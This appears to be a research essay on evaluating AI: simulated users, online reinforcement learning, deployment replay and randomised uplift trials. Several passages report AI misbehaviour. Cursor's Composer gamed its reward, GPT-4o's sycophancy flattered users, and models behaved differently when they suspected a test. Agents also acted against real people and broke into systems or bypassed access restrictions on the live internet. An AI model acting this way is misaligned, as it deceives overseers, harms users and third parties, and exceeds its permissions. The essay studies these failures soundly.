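The simplest way to simulate a person is to write a profile and ask a model to answer as that person. The profile might give an age, a gender and a political party, or describe what a customer wants. In τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, a model plays a customer with private instructions, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle.

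A richer simulation, often called a digital twin, imitates a specific person using what that person has said. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI voice interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, then put each transcript into a model's prompt and told the model to imitate that person.

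Developers can also train a model on human responses. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a version of the open model Llama 3.1 trained on more than 10 million choices that about 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. The method resembles behavioural cloning in robotics, because the model learns to predict what the person did next.

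### What an accuracy figure means

In the 2024 version of their study, Park and colleagues reported 85% accuracy on the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes. People often answer the same question differently two weeks later, so the team divided the simulations' accuracy by the rate at which people matched their own earlier answers. The simulations therefore matched fewer than 85% of people's actual answers.

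Park and colleagues have since repeated the work with a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. The table shows how often each method matched people's original answers to 150 survey questions.

| Basis of the prediction | Matches |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
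| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% |

The best simulation reaches 92% of people's own consistency (72.8 ÷ 79.5), but giving everyone the most common answer reaches 75% (59.3 ÷ 79.5) without using any information about the individual. It is more useful to measure how much of the distance from 59.3% to 79.5% a simulation covers. The best one covers about two-thirds, and the one based on demographics covers about a twentieth.

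A simulation can also match a person's answers more often than those answers match each other. Suppose someone would answer "yes" to a question nine times out of ten, depending on their mood. Two of their answers will match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a simulation that always answers "yes" will match their answer 90% of the time. It could score above 100% on the ratio even though it never answers "no", as the person sometimes does.

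Interviews improved predictions of behaviour less than predictions of attitudes. Participants also played five economic games for real money, including one in which they decided how much to share with a stranger. The best-informed simulations predicted their choices no better than guessing the average choice in each game.

### Digital twins in new studies

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Columbia University, tested digital twins on questions that were less like the ones used to build them. The researchers built each twin by giving a model one person's earlier answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning and preferences. They then ran 19 new studies with 1,784 of these people and their twins, measuring 164 outcomes, including willingness to share a news article and attitudes to hiring by algorithm.

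The twins scored 74.8% on a measure that gives partial credit for near misses. For example, an answer one point off on a seven-point scale counts as 83%. The 500 answers added little accuracy, since the same model scored 73.4% with no information about the person. Random answers scored 62.9%.

They did help the twins distinguish one person from another, but only slightly. Across participants, the average correlation between a person's answer and their twin's was 0.20, which means the twins accounted for about 4% of the variation between people. A company that used twins to identify its most likely customers would miss most of that variation.

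Group averages were also off, by 0.35 standard deviations on average. By the team's rough calculation, asking about ten real people would give an equally good estimate. Adding more twins would not help, because their errors tend to be in the same direction and don't cancel out.

Some of these errors were systematic. The twins' answers varied less than people's for 154 of the 164 outcomes. They knew more facts than the real people did, trusted others more and were more comfortable with technology. They were more accurate for people with higher incomes, more education and moderate politics. People tend to keep whichever option someone has selected for them in advance, and the twins showed this tendency strongly in a classic experiment but not in a new one. The model's training data probably included descriptions of the classic experiment, so success on published experiments is weak evidence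 that twins will succeed on new ones.

Park and colleagues got better results with interviews and a newer model. Their best simulation matched its own person 73% of the time and a generic simulation only 64% of the time, so it wasn't just repeating the model's default answers. The questions may explain part of the difference between the two studies. Park and colleagues used standard survey questions, which are closer to what people discuss in an interview than Peng and colleagues' new experiments were to their questionnaires.

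### Centaur and its critics

Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on people whose choices it had not seen. They scored each model by the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to people's actual choices, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44 and specialised psychological models scored 0.56, which correspond to typical probabilities of 64% and 57% for the actual choice. Centaur still did better when the researchers changed an experiment's story from spaceships to magic carpets. It also predicted choices in a logical reasoning test better than Llama did, although its training had included no such tests.

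These scores come from predicting one choice at a time, given the person's real earlier choices. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues argue in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) that a simulated participant has the harder task of producing a whole sequence of choices on its own. For example, a person might play two slot machines, one paying out 80% of the time and the other 20%, whose odds swap after 50 turns. A model that always predicts "the same machine as last time" will be right on most turns when it is given the person's last choice, but it will never switch machines when it plays on its own.

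When Centaur played this game alone, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs not at all. Ordinary Llama behaved more like the standard learning model that the team used for comparison. Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur do three other tasks alone and found its behaviour similar to people's. Namazova and colleagues repeated one of those tasks, looked at how choices changed from turn to turn, and found large differences between Centaur and people.

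*Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (Liu and Ding, 2025) replaced the instructions for four tasks with an order to choose the letter J every time. A model that followed the order would no longer have matched the human participants' choices. Centaur predicted those choices less well than before, but still better than the specialised models in all four tasks. It seems to rely partly on patterns in the sequence of choices. That is a serious weakness in a simulated participant, because researchers often want to know what will happen when they change the instructions.

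### A medical trial that simulated patients did not predict

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., 2026) tested whether simulated users could reveal a failure that real users would encounter. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday illness and agreed on the best response to each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

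The team then recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups could each consult one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The fourth could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Participants read a scenario, chose a response and named the conditions they thought relevant. Each group provided 600 answers.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right response |
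|---|---|---|
| Models alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |

People with a model chose the right response about as often as people without one, but the odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher in the group without a model.

The models' replies included a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because people had not given enough information. In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information, and the user added more symptoms later in only seven of those. Participants then failed to pick out the good suggestions. The replies mentioned 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, about a third of them correct, and the participants' final lists of conditions were only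 slightly more accurate. The models also made mistakes. Two people described symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

For the simulated version, Bean and colleagues gave another model the scenario and told it to act as a patient without medical knowledge. These simulated patients did worse than the models alone at naming conditions, so they reproduced part of the problem. But they didn't indicate which scenarios would cause trouble, because their success at naming conditions in a scenario was unrelated to real people's, and their success at choosing a response was only weakly related. They also varied too little: in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose the right response or all ten chose a wrong one.

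The participants used models from 2024, and newer models may be better at asking about symptoms. But better medical advice would not make the simulated patients more realistic.

### Why simulated users are too easy to help

Customer-service agents can succeed more often with simulated users than with real ones. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks, then gave the same tasks to 31 simulators. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most helpful ones.

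The simulators stated their needs too clearly. A real customer might ask for help with a return and give only a first name, while a simulator would often supply a full name, email address, order number and date at once. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. The simulators were also too cooperative. When something went wrong, people complained, while simulators tended to politely suggest trying another way. The agent therefore had less practice with vague or impatient customers.

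Flaws in simulated customers can distort an agent's training even when the agent still completes the task. Jain and Sandhu tested the same agent with seven customer simulators and found that its average score varied by 15 points. The simulators' most common fault was giving information before the agent asked for it, although their instructions forbade this. This had little effect on whether the agent succeeded, but in successful conversations the agent made about one fewer tool call. An agent trained with such customers would earn full reward without learning to gather the information itself.

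Simulated users can make an agent look better or worse than it does with real people. Seshadri and colleagues found that they overstated success on moderately difficult tasks but understated it on the hardest ones, where simulated users had failed all five attempts and real Americans succeeded 31% of the time. Part of this could be chance, because five simulated attempts per task is a small sample for judging difficulty. The average gap between real and simulated success was 12 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20 for speakers of African American Vernacular English, so developers who rely on simulators may miss problems that affect some groups more than others.

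More capable models are not reliably better at simulating users. When Zhou and colleagues prompted a simulator with a description of how real customers behave, some of its behaviors became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell. Training on real conversations may work better. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes user models trained this way and reports that assistants' apparent performance was substantially lower with them. Zhou and colleagues also saw lower success with such models, but attributed it to the models' difficulty following instructions rather than to greater realism.

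Simulated people can sound human without being reliable substitutes for real ones. In a small blind test in *PersonaForge* (2026), judges took simulated conversations for real ones 72% of the time, compared with 75% for genuine conversations. But *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) points out that a simulated user can sound natural while approving broken work. In its experiments, four existing sets of tests for simulators failed to detect that simulated users had been altered to favour one agent over others.

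### Which uses survive

Simulated people are most useful when mistakes do little harm and real people will check the result. Before anyone recruits participants, they can show that an agent gets stuck or that a survey question is confusing. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

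Simulations can also narrow down a list of theories. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) had AI agents propose theories of how people choose between two products, test them on Centaur and revise the weaker ones. After 25 rounds and about 24 hours of computing on one chip, the team checked the two surviving theories against ten experiments with people. Their prediction errors were 0.021 and 0.034, compared with 0.110 and 0.161 for two classic theories. Centaur only had to imitate people well enough to show which theory was better. The researchers advise switching to people once the theories make similar predictions or the experiments differ too much from Centaur's training data.

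Simulated group averages are more useful for predicting the direction of an effect than its size. In five experiments, Park and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 between simulated and real effects, so the simulations were good at telling large effects from small ones. But the simulated effects were typically 4.9 times too large. The number of participants needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of its size, so a researcher who planned a study from these simulations would recruit only about 1/24 of the people needed (4.9² ≈ 24).

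Simulations are a poor substitute for people when studying one individual, an unfamiliar situation or a rare reaction. The design of a simulation rules out some rare reactions. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) notes that a τ-bench customer cannot decide against the purchase, because its instructions fix the goal in advance. Other rare reactions are missing from the data, since by the rule of three a developer would need about 3,000 real conversations to be 95% sure of seeing at least one example of a reaction that affects one customer in 1,000.

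### Why simulators go out of date

A simulator learns from how people behaved in the past, and AI is changing how they behave. Someone who has used chatbots for two years may describe symptoms more fully than Bean and colleagues' participants did in 2024, or may trust the answers less. A new assistant can also change how its own users behave. If it asks good questions, people can start with a vague message and give details when asked, but a simulator trained on older conversations will still open the way those users did. None of these studies measured how quickly such changes happen.

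Park and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Claude Opus 5.5 distorted people's answers in different ways, so a correction developed for one model may not work if researchers switch to another.

Developers therefore have to keep collecting new human responses to retrain and check the simulator. When Park and colleagues trained an open model on other participants' answers to the same survey questions, its accuracy rose from 69.0% to 75.2%. Developers should check the simulator on people whose answers weren't used in training, or it may only appear to have improved.

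These checks can be quick for short conversations. By the formula for comparing two success rates, detecting a gap as large as the one between 63.6% and 77.8% takes about 160 human conversations and as many simulated ones. The human conversations would take less than 30 hours in total, and many people can take part at once. Detecting a gap of three percentage points would take about 4,000 human conversations. But checking whether a simulated student remembers as much next term as real students do would still take a term.

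## What can be learned only from products in real use?

People who use a product for their own purposes react to it in ways that paid raters and simulated users only partly reproduce. Developers can record some of these reactions within seconds and train on them the same day. Other effects take months to appear, or are so rare that nobody sees them until people have used the product millions of times.

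### The signals users give

Many signals come from things users do anyway. When a coding assistant suggests a line, the programmer either accepts it or keeps typing. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports how often programmers accept suggestions and how many of the accepted characters they keep, because people sometimes accept code and then delete it.

| Signal | When it arrives | What it can miss |
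|---|---|---|
| Accepting a suggestion | Seconds | Whether the code works |
| Keeping or undoing an edit | Minutes to days | Faults the user hasn't noticed |
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Seconds | Anything that happens after the conversation |
| Coming back to the product | Days to months | Whether the product is doing the user any good |
| Reporting an incident | Unpredictable | Failures that nobody recognises or reports |

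The simplest way to use these signals is to store them and include them in the next round of training. Developers also run A/B tests, in which they randomly assign users to the old or new version and compare their responses, usually to decide whether to release the new one. The fastest method is reinforcement learning on live traffic, in which users' responses serve as the reward and the developer repeatedly replaces the deployed model with an updated one.

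### Cursor's training on live traffic

Cursor makes a code editor with built-in AI. Its Tab model predicts the programmer's next change and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company trained it on users' responses in 2025. In their simplified example, the model earns 0.75 when a user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 when the user rejects it, and 0 when it shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

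0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

Showing a suggestion therefore has a higher expected reward than showing nothing only when p is above 25%, so the model learns when to suggest nothing as well as what to suggest. The actual reward also depends on the suggestion's length and whether it leads to further suggestions.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the gain came almost entirely from showing programmers fewer suggestions they didn't want.

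Like Meta with Llama 2, Cursor needs fresh feedback on each new version of its model, and it can get that feedback only by releasing the version to users. Each round of release and feedback took Cursor's Tab team only 1.5 to 2 hours, long enough for about 25 to 33 million requests.

By March 2026 Cursor was using the method for Composer, a model that edits files and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. The team collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns the users' responses into rewards, updates the model and runs automatic tests to check that it hasn't got worse. If the results are good, users get the new version. Cursor could have trained Composer entirely in simulated coding environments, but Jackson and colleagues say that the person directing the model is much harder to simulate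 than the computer.

In A/B tests, users kept Composer's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Such small gains take a lot of traffic to detect. If users had previously kept half the edits, a relative gain of 2.28% would raise the share to 51.1%, and detecting that would take about 30,000 edits in each group by the usual sample-size formula. The real requirement is higher because one programmer may make hundreds of similar edits. A company with Cursor's traffic can meet it quickly, but a new company with a few hundred customers can't.

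Composer also learned to exploit its rewards. Cursor originally threw out examples with invalid commands, so Composer began issuing them on tasks it was likely to fail, which spared it the penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Later, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor fixed this by changing the reward after monitoring showed the trend.

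Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in real use, because users complain when their work doesn't get done. That helps only when users can recognise a bad result at the time. Composer's users usually respond within an hour of an edit, but the team expects future agents to work alone for several hours before a person looks at the result. Feedback would then be less frequent but more informative, since the user would be judging finished work, and a training cycle that depends on it would take at least as long as the task.

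### How quick ratings misled OpenAI

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the ratings probably made the problem worse.

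Before release, the update generally did well in OpenAI's automatic tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty. OpenAI released the update because of the positive response from users.

A larger A/B test might not have helped. The training had rewarded immediate approval, and the test measured much the same thing, so testing with more users would have given OpenAI a more precise estimate of how much people liked the flattery.

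VentureBeat (2025) reported that, after the release, users found ChatGPT praised almost any idea, including harmful ones. OpenAI says the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the old model, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder (2025) reported on Tuesday that free users already had the old version back and that paying users would get it later that day. Real use exposed the flattery within days, but it could not have shown that quickly whether anyone came to lasting harm.

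OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy and letting expert testers' concerns block a release even when A/B results are good. It also promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which takes longer to measure.

Suppose a user asks whether to leave a job and start a business, gives an enthusiastic answer a thumbs-up that evening, and runs out of savings eight months later. The rating could reflect only a guess about how the decision would turn out. Collecting a million such ratings averages out differences between individual users, but it doesn't show whether the advice they liked also helped them. To measure that, the developer has to follow users for eight months and compare them with similar users who got more cautious answers.

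OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so it would have had to keep some users on an old version for the whole eight months, even if it had found faults in that version.

### Failures too rare to see in advance

Some failures matter even if they happen only once in a million uses. By the rule of three, it takes about three million uses without a failure to show with 95% confidence that its rate is below one in a million. Cursor's Tab model handles that many requests in 11 minutes, but a product used 1,000 times a day would need more than eight years.

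Three million uses may also be too few. If users and monitoring software notice only one failure in ten, a failure rate of one in a million looks like one in ten million, and the developer needs 30 million uses in which nobody notices anything wrong. The developer may never learn that a model gave bad medical advice, though a typo in code may show up at once.

The product also has to be considerably safer than the target to have a good chance of passing. Even a product with a true failure rate of one in ten million has only a 74% chance of getting through three million uses without a failure. After a substantial update, the developer has to start counting again unless it has good reason to think the change doesn't affect that type of failure.

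### Self-driving cars

In 2016 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied the same arithmetic to self-driving cars. There were about 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. Self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they did no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

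Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has now driven almost that far with a much larger fleet. Waymo (2023) described two collisions serious enough to report to the police in its first million miles without a human driver. The company says it had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver in five metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026. At its reported pace of more than 4 million miles a week, its fleet would cover RAND's distance in about 16 months.

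Deaths are still too rare to support a precise comparison. At the national rate RAND used, human drivers would be involved in about three deaths over 270 million miles. Injuries are far more common. Waymo reports 841 fewer crashes with injuries than its benchmark for human drivers, an 82% reduction. That works out to about 185 crashes, compared with about 1,030 expected for human drivers, a difference far too large to be chance.

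Waymo also reports 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. A rough calculation from its published figures suggests that human drivers would have had about 60 such crashes, while Waymo had about three. With so few, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere between 85% and 99%. This is strong evidence that the cars are safer where they drive, but Quartz (2026) notes that they drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The results are much weaker evidence of how safe the cars would be elsewhere, such as on a snowy mountain road.

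Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists known for their scepticism about rapid AI progress, use self-driving cars to argue that real-world learning will stay slow. As Transformer describes the argument, the cars followed a path similar to that of AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess in four hours by playing itself, but took decades because safety and other practical constraints limited how much developers could learn from each round. AlphaZero could lose millions of games without hurting anyone, but a car company can't let its cars crash to find out which manoeuvres are dangerous. It has to improve the system with what it already knows, test it cautiously and gradually extend it to more roads.

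Waymo's record fits this argument but also shows that the pace can increase. The company had driven about a million driverless miles by early 2023 and more than 270 million by mid-2026. Once the cars were safe enough to operate without a driver, Waymo could collect evidence on many streets at once. Cursor could move quickly from the start because a rejected code suggestion wastes only a second or two of a programmer's time. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore strongest for products whose early mistakes can injure people or cause irreversible damage. Coding agents could become such products as companies let them act on live systems with less supervision.

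### Why tests before release do not settle the matter

Tests could replace more of this experience if models behaved the same way in tests as in real use. However, models often suspect that they are being tested, which the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) treats as a problem for oversight. Anthropic has looked for this suspicion in models' internal activity. According to figures quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), this suspicion shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe than it is.

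Models can behave better or worse in tests than in real use. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice describes a quick experiment with a task that offered a tempting shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference with Fable 5.1. But all six models studied in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) handled warnings and restrictions worse in tests than in real use.

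Hsu and Arnesen also found that telling a model it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed its results substantially. Naming the true purpose had the opposite effect to naming a false one. This may explain peralice's result, because the added line mentioned both the test and its purpose. Because the error depends on the purpose the model infers, a developer can't correct a test score by a fixed amount.

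Replaying real conversations avoids much of this problem. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last reply and has the new model write another. Software then checks the new replies for unwanted behaviour. OpenAI used about 1.3 million conversations to predict how often 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour would occur after release. The median prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, although the worst errors were about ten times larger. When asked to spot tests, GPT-5.2 flagged 5.1% of the replayed conversations, 5.4% of real ones and nearly all the traditional tests.

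The method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and a million replayed conversations have only about a 10% chance of including a failure that happens once in ten million. It also requires conversations from users of an earlier product, who may ask a better model for different things. Because the replay stops after one reply, it can't show how a person would respond to that reply, or whether they would be better off months later. Outside auditors rarely have recent conversations to replay. When OpenAI used 100,000 conversations from a public collection instead of its own data, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

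Agent sessions are harder to replay because agents act on files and websites that keep changing, and letting an unreleased model repeat those actions could cause damage. For coding agents, OpenAI gave another model access to the original files and records of earlier commands and had it imitate the software tools' responses. A model that tried to tell these simulated sessions from real ones did no better than chance.

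The alternative is to test agents on the live internet, where several tests went wrong in 2026. AISI gave agents internet access in a cybersecurity test to match what a real attacker would have, and some of them acted against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most testing around the start of October, with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports separate incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems after a misconfigured test environment left them connected to the internet. A later Anthropic assessment found that Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet. A model that has learned to expect tests may therefore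 act recklessly when the consequences are real.

Problems also arose during ordinary tasks. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website and bypassing restrictions to access data that required a token or a fee. The effects were minimal, but in October Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Until it restores access, those evaluations can't show how a new model behaves on live websites.

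## Why are randomised trials with people slow, and what do they reveal?

To measure what people achieve with a new model's help, researchers run randomised trials, in which chance decides who works with AI and who works without it, or which tasks each person does with AI. Replaying old conversations shows only how the model would reply. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, so a large difference in results is probably due to the AI.

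Most of these trials take months because the organisers have to prepare the tasks, find suitable people and wait for the outcome. The results have contradicted expert forecasts and even participants' own impressions of how much AI helped them.

### Which stages could go faster

The organisers first design the trial, choosing a task, a measure of success and what the group without AI may use instead. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people with experience of such trials, which had a median of 110 participants. One interviewee pointed out that the organisers of a trial about misuse have to choose one route to the harmful goal, so a finding that AI didn't help on that route is weak evidence about the others. AI can draft a design quickly, but a poor choice at this stage can waste the work done in all the later stages.

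A pilot tests the design on a small scale. Another interviewee suggested having AI agents try the tasks first, which could cheaply expose confusing instructions or ways to cheat. Paskov and colleagues recommend using agents only to supplement human participants.

The trial then needs ethics approval. Software can prepare the application, but the committee's decision can still take months.

Money speeds up recruitment when suitable participants are common, but it helps less with specialists. One researcher, for example, studied law students because practising lawyers cost too much. Researchers cannot recruit real attackers at any price, so trials about misuse rely on students or professionals as stand-ins.

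The next stage is running the trial, and its minimum length depends on the outcome being measured, however many people take part. The medical-advice and persuasion trials needed only a short session from each participant, but a trial that measures lasting learning can take months.

The AI company may also change the model during a long trial. One interviewee noticed that a model had started refusing more requests even though its name had not changed, so early and late participants in a three-month study would have used different systems. Developers could prevent this by keeping a fixed version available to researchers.

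Analysis is the easiest stage for software to shorten, since the data has already arrived.

### METR's developer trials

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, ran the best-known trial of AI and programming. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. Each programmer listed real tasks that needed doing, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each one. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. The researchers measured

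S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1.

AI increased the time programmers took by an estimated 19%, so a task that took two hours without AI took about 2 hours 23 minutes with it. Before starting, the programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists had predicted a saving of 39%, and machine-learning experts 38%.

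The researchers randomised tasks rather than people, so they could compare each programmer's work with and without AI, which made differences in skill matter less. The result was still imprecise, with a 95% interval of +2% to +39% for the change in time taken. The trial also covered only one kind of programmer, using the tools of early 2025. A reanalysis, *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, assumed that the effect varies between groups as much as effects do in medical and economic trials. Under that assumption, repeat trials could find anything from a 55% decrease to a 193% increase in time taken.

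The programmers worked for about 490 hours in total, or roughly 31 hours each, so the outcome didn't require a long trial, although the data came from five months of ordinary work. At $150 an hour, their pay would come to about $74,000. The researchers also labelled 143 hours of screen recordings by hand to see how the time was spent, and software could probably do much of that now.

METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports these results:

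| Trial and group | Programmers | Change in task time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, returning programmers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, new programmers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

At face value, the follow-up suggests a modest saving, though both intervals include no effect. METR believes the true saving was probably larger, and its *Progress Report* (2026) calls this trial method "now unreliable".

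One reason is that more programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, so those most enthusiastic about AI were missing. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably led more of them to refuse.

Between 30% and 50% of those who did join said they hadn't submitted certain tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Suppose a programmer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would save 60% of the time on four of them and 10% on the other six. The average saving is 30%, but if the programmer withholds the four, the trial measures only 10%.

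Time measurements had also become less reliable, because some programmers started an agent on one task and worked on another while they waited. If giving instructions takes ten minutes and the agent then runs for fifty, the programmer could reasonably report anything from ten minutes to an hour.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found some support for METR's explanation. AI reduced the time tasks took by 6% overall, but by 12% on tasks where programmers had expected a substantial saving. If the withheld tasks were mostly of this kind, leaving them out would have lowered the estimate. The size of the error remains unknown because there are no results for the withheld tasks.

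The first trial had a milder version of the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes withholding tasks that seemed too important or daunting to attempt without AI.

### How adoption removes the control group

Any trial that compares AI with no AI becomes harder to recruit for once the AI is useful. People who depend on a tool don't want to give it up, and those who still agree are less typical. One of METR's programmers compared working without AI to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to Uber.

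Participants who agree to work without AI may use it anyway. An interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that patients in a drug trial usually can't get the drug themselves, whereas someone in an internet-only group can easily open a chatbot. Organisers can supply locked-down laptops, block websites or let participants admit to cheating without penalty. These measures work best in short, closely supervised sessions, which are less like ordinary work.

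METR has proposed running shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay, so that programmers will accept a few days without AI. It has also proposed assigning each programmer to use AI for either all tasks or none. Programmers would then have no reason to withhold particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join, and the trial would be less able to detect an effect.

Surveys don't require anyone to stop using AI. METR asked 349 technical workers how much AI had changed the value of their work, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR (2026) gives reasons to doubt such large figures. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly programmers had judged their own speed in the first trial.

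Speed and value can also differ because AI changes which tasks people choose. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) distinguishes uplift on the tasks people would have done without AI, uplift on the tasks they choose once they have it, and uplift in the total value of their work. Suppose a programmer would have spent an eight-hour day fixing bugs, and AI would cut that to six hours. The uplift on that task is 8 ÷ 6, or about 1.3. Instead, the programmer uses AI to spend the day building a dashboard that would have taken 40 hours by hand, an uplift of 5. If the dashboard is worth 1.5 times as much as the bug fixes, the uplift in value is 1.5. A programmer who reports working five times faster may be right about the dashboard, but would not have spent 40 hours building it without AI.

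Researchers can also compare companies that adopted AI at different times. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records of 300 million work events at 718 firms and found that AI coding tools raised coding productivity, but firms' software output did not rise to match. With AI agents, code took longer to review and more of it needed revision. A trial that timed only individual programmers could miss these effects. Comparing firms this way requires some that have not yet adopted the tool, so it also becomes harder as adoption spreads.

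METR's newest design compares AI models with each other, so nobody has to work without AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot, randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. They all tried to make the same model-training program run faster, with up to eight hours of active work each. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because everyone had the same task, participants couldn't keep the tasks best suited to AI out of the study.

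The pilot can't show how much faster either group worked than people without AI, and one task is a narrow basis for conclusions about research in general. Researchers could chain comparisons between models. If a later model were 1.5 times faster than Fable 5 on the same task, it would be about 2.7 times faster than Opus 4.6. But the errors in each estimate would accumulate.

*We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes estimating once how long about 50 tasks take without AI, then timing people as they do those tasks with each new model. If the tasks took an hour each on average, a round would cost roughly $10,000. That is cheap enough to repeat often, but any error in the original estimates would distort every later result. METR's first participants misjudged whether AI sped up or slowed down their own work, so researchers need to check such estimates while people can still do the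 tasks without AI.

### A laboratory trial with novices

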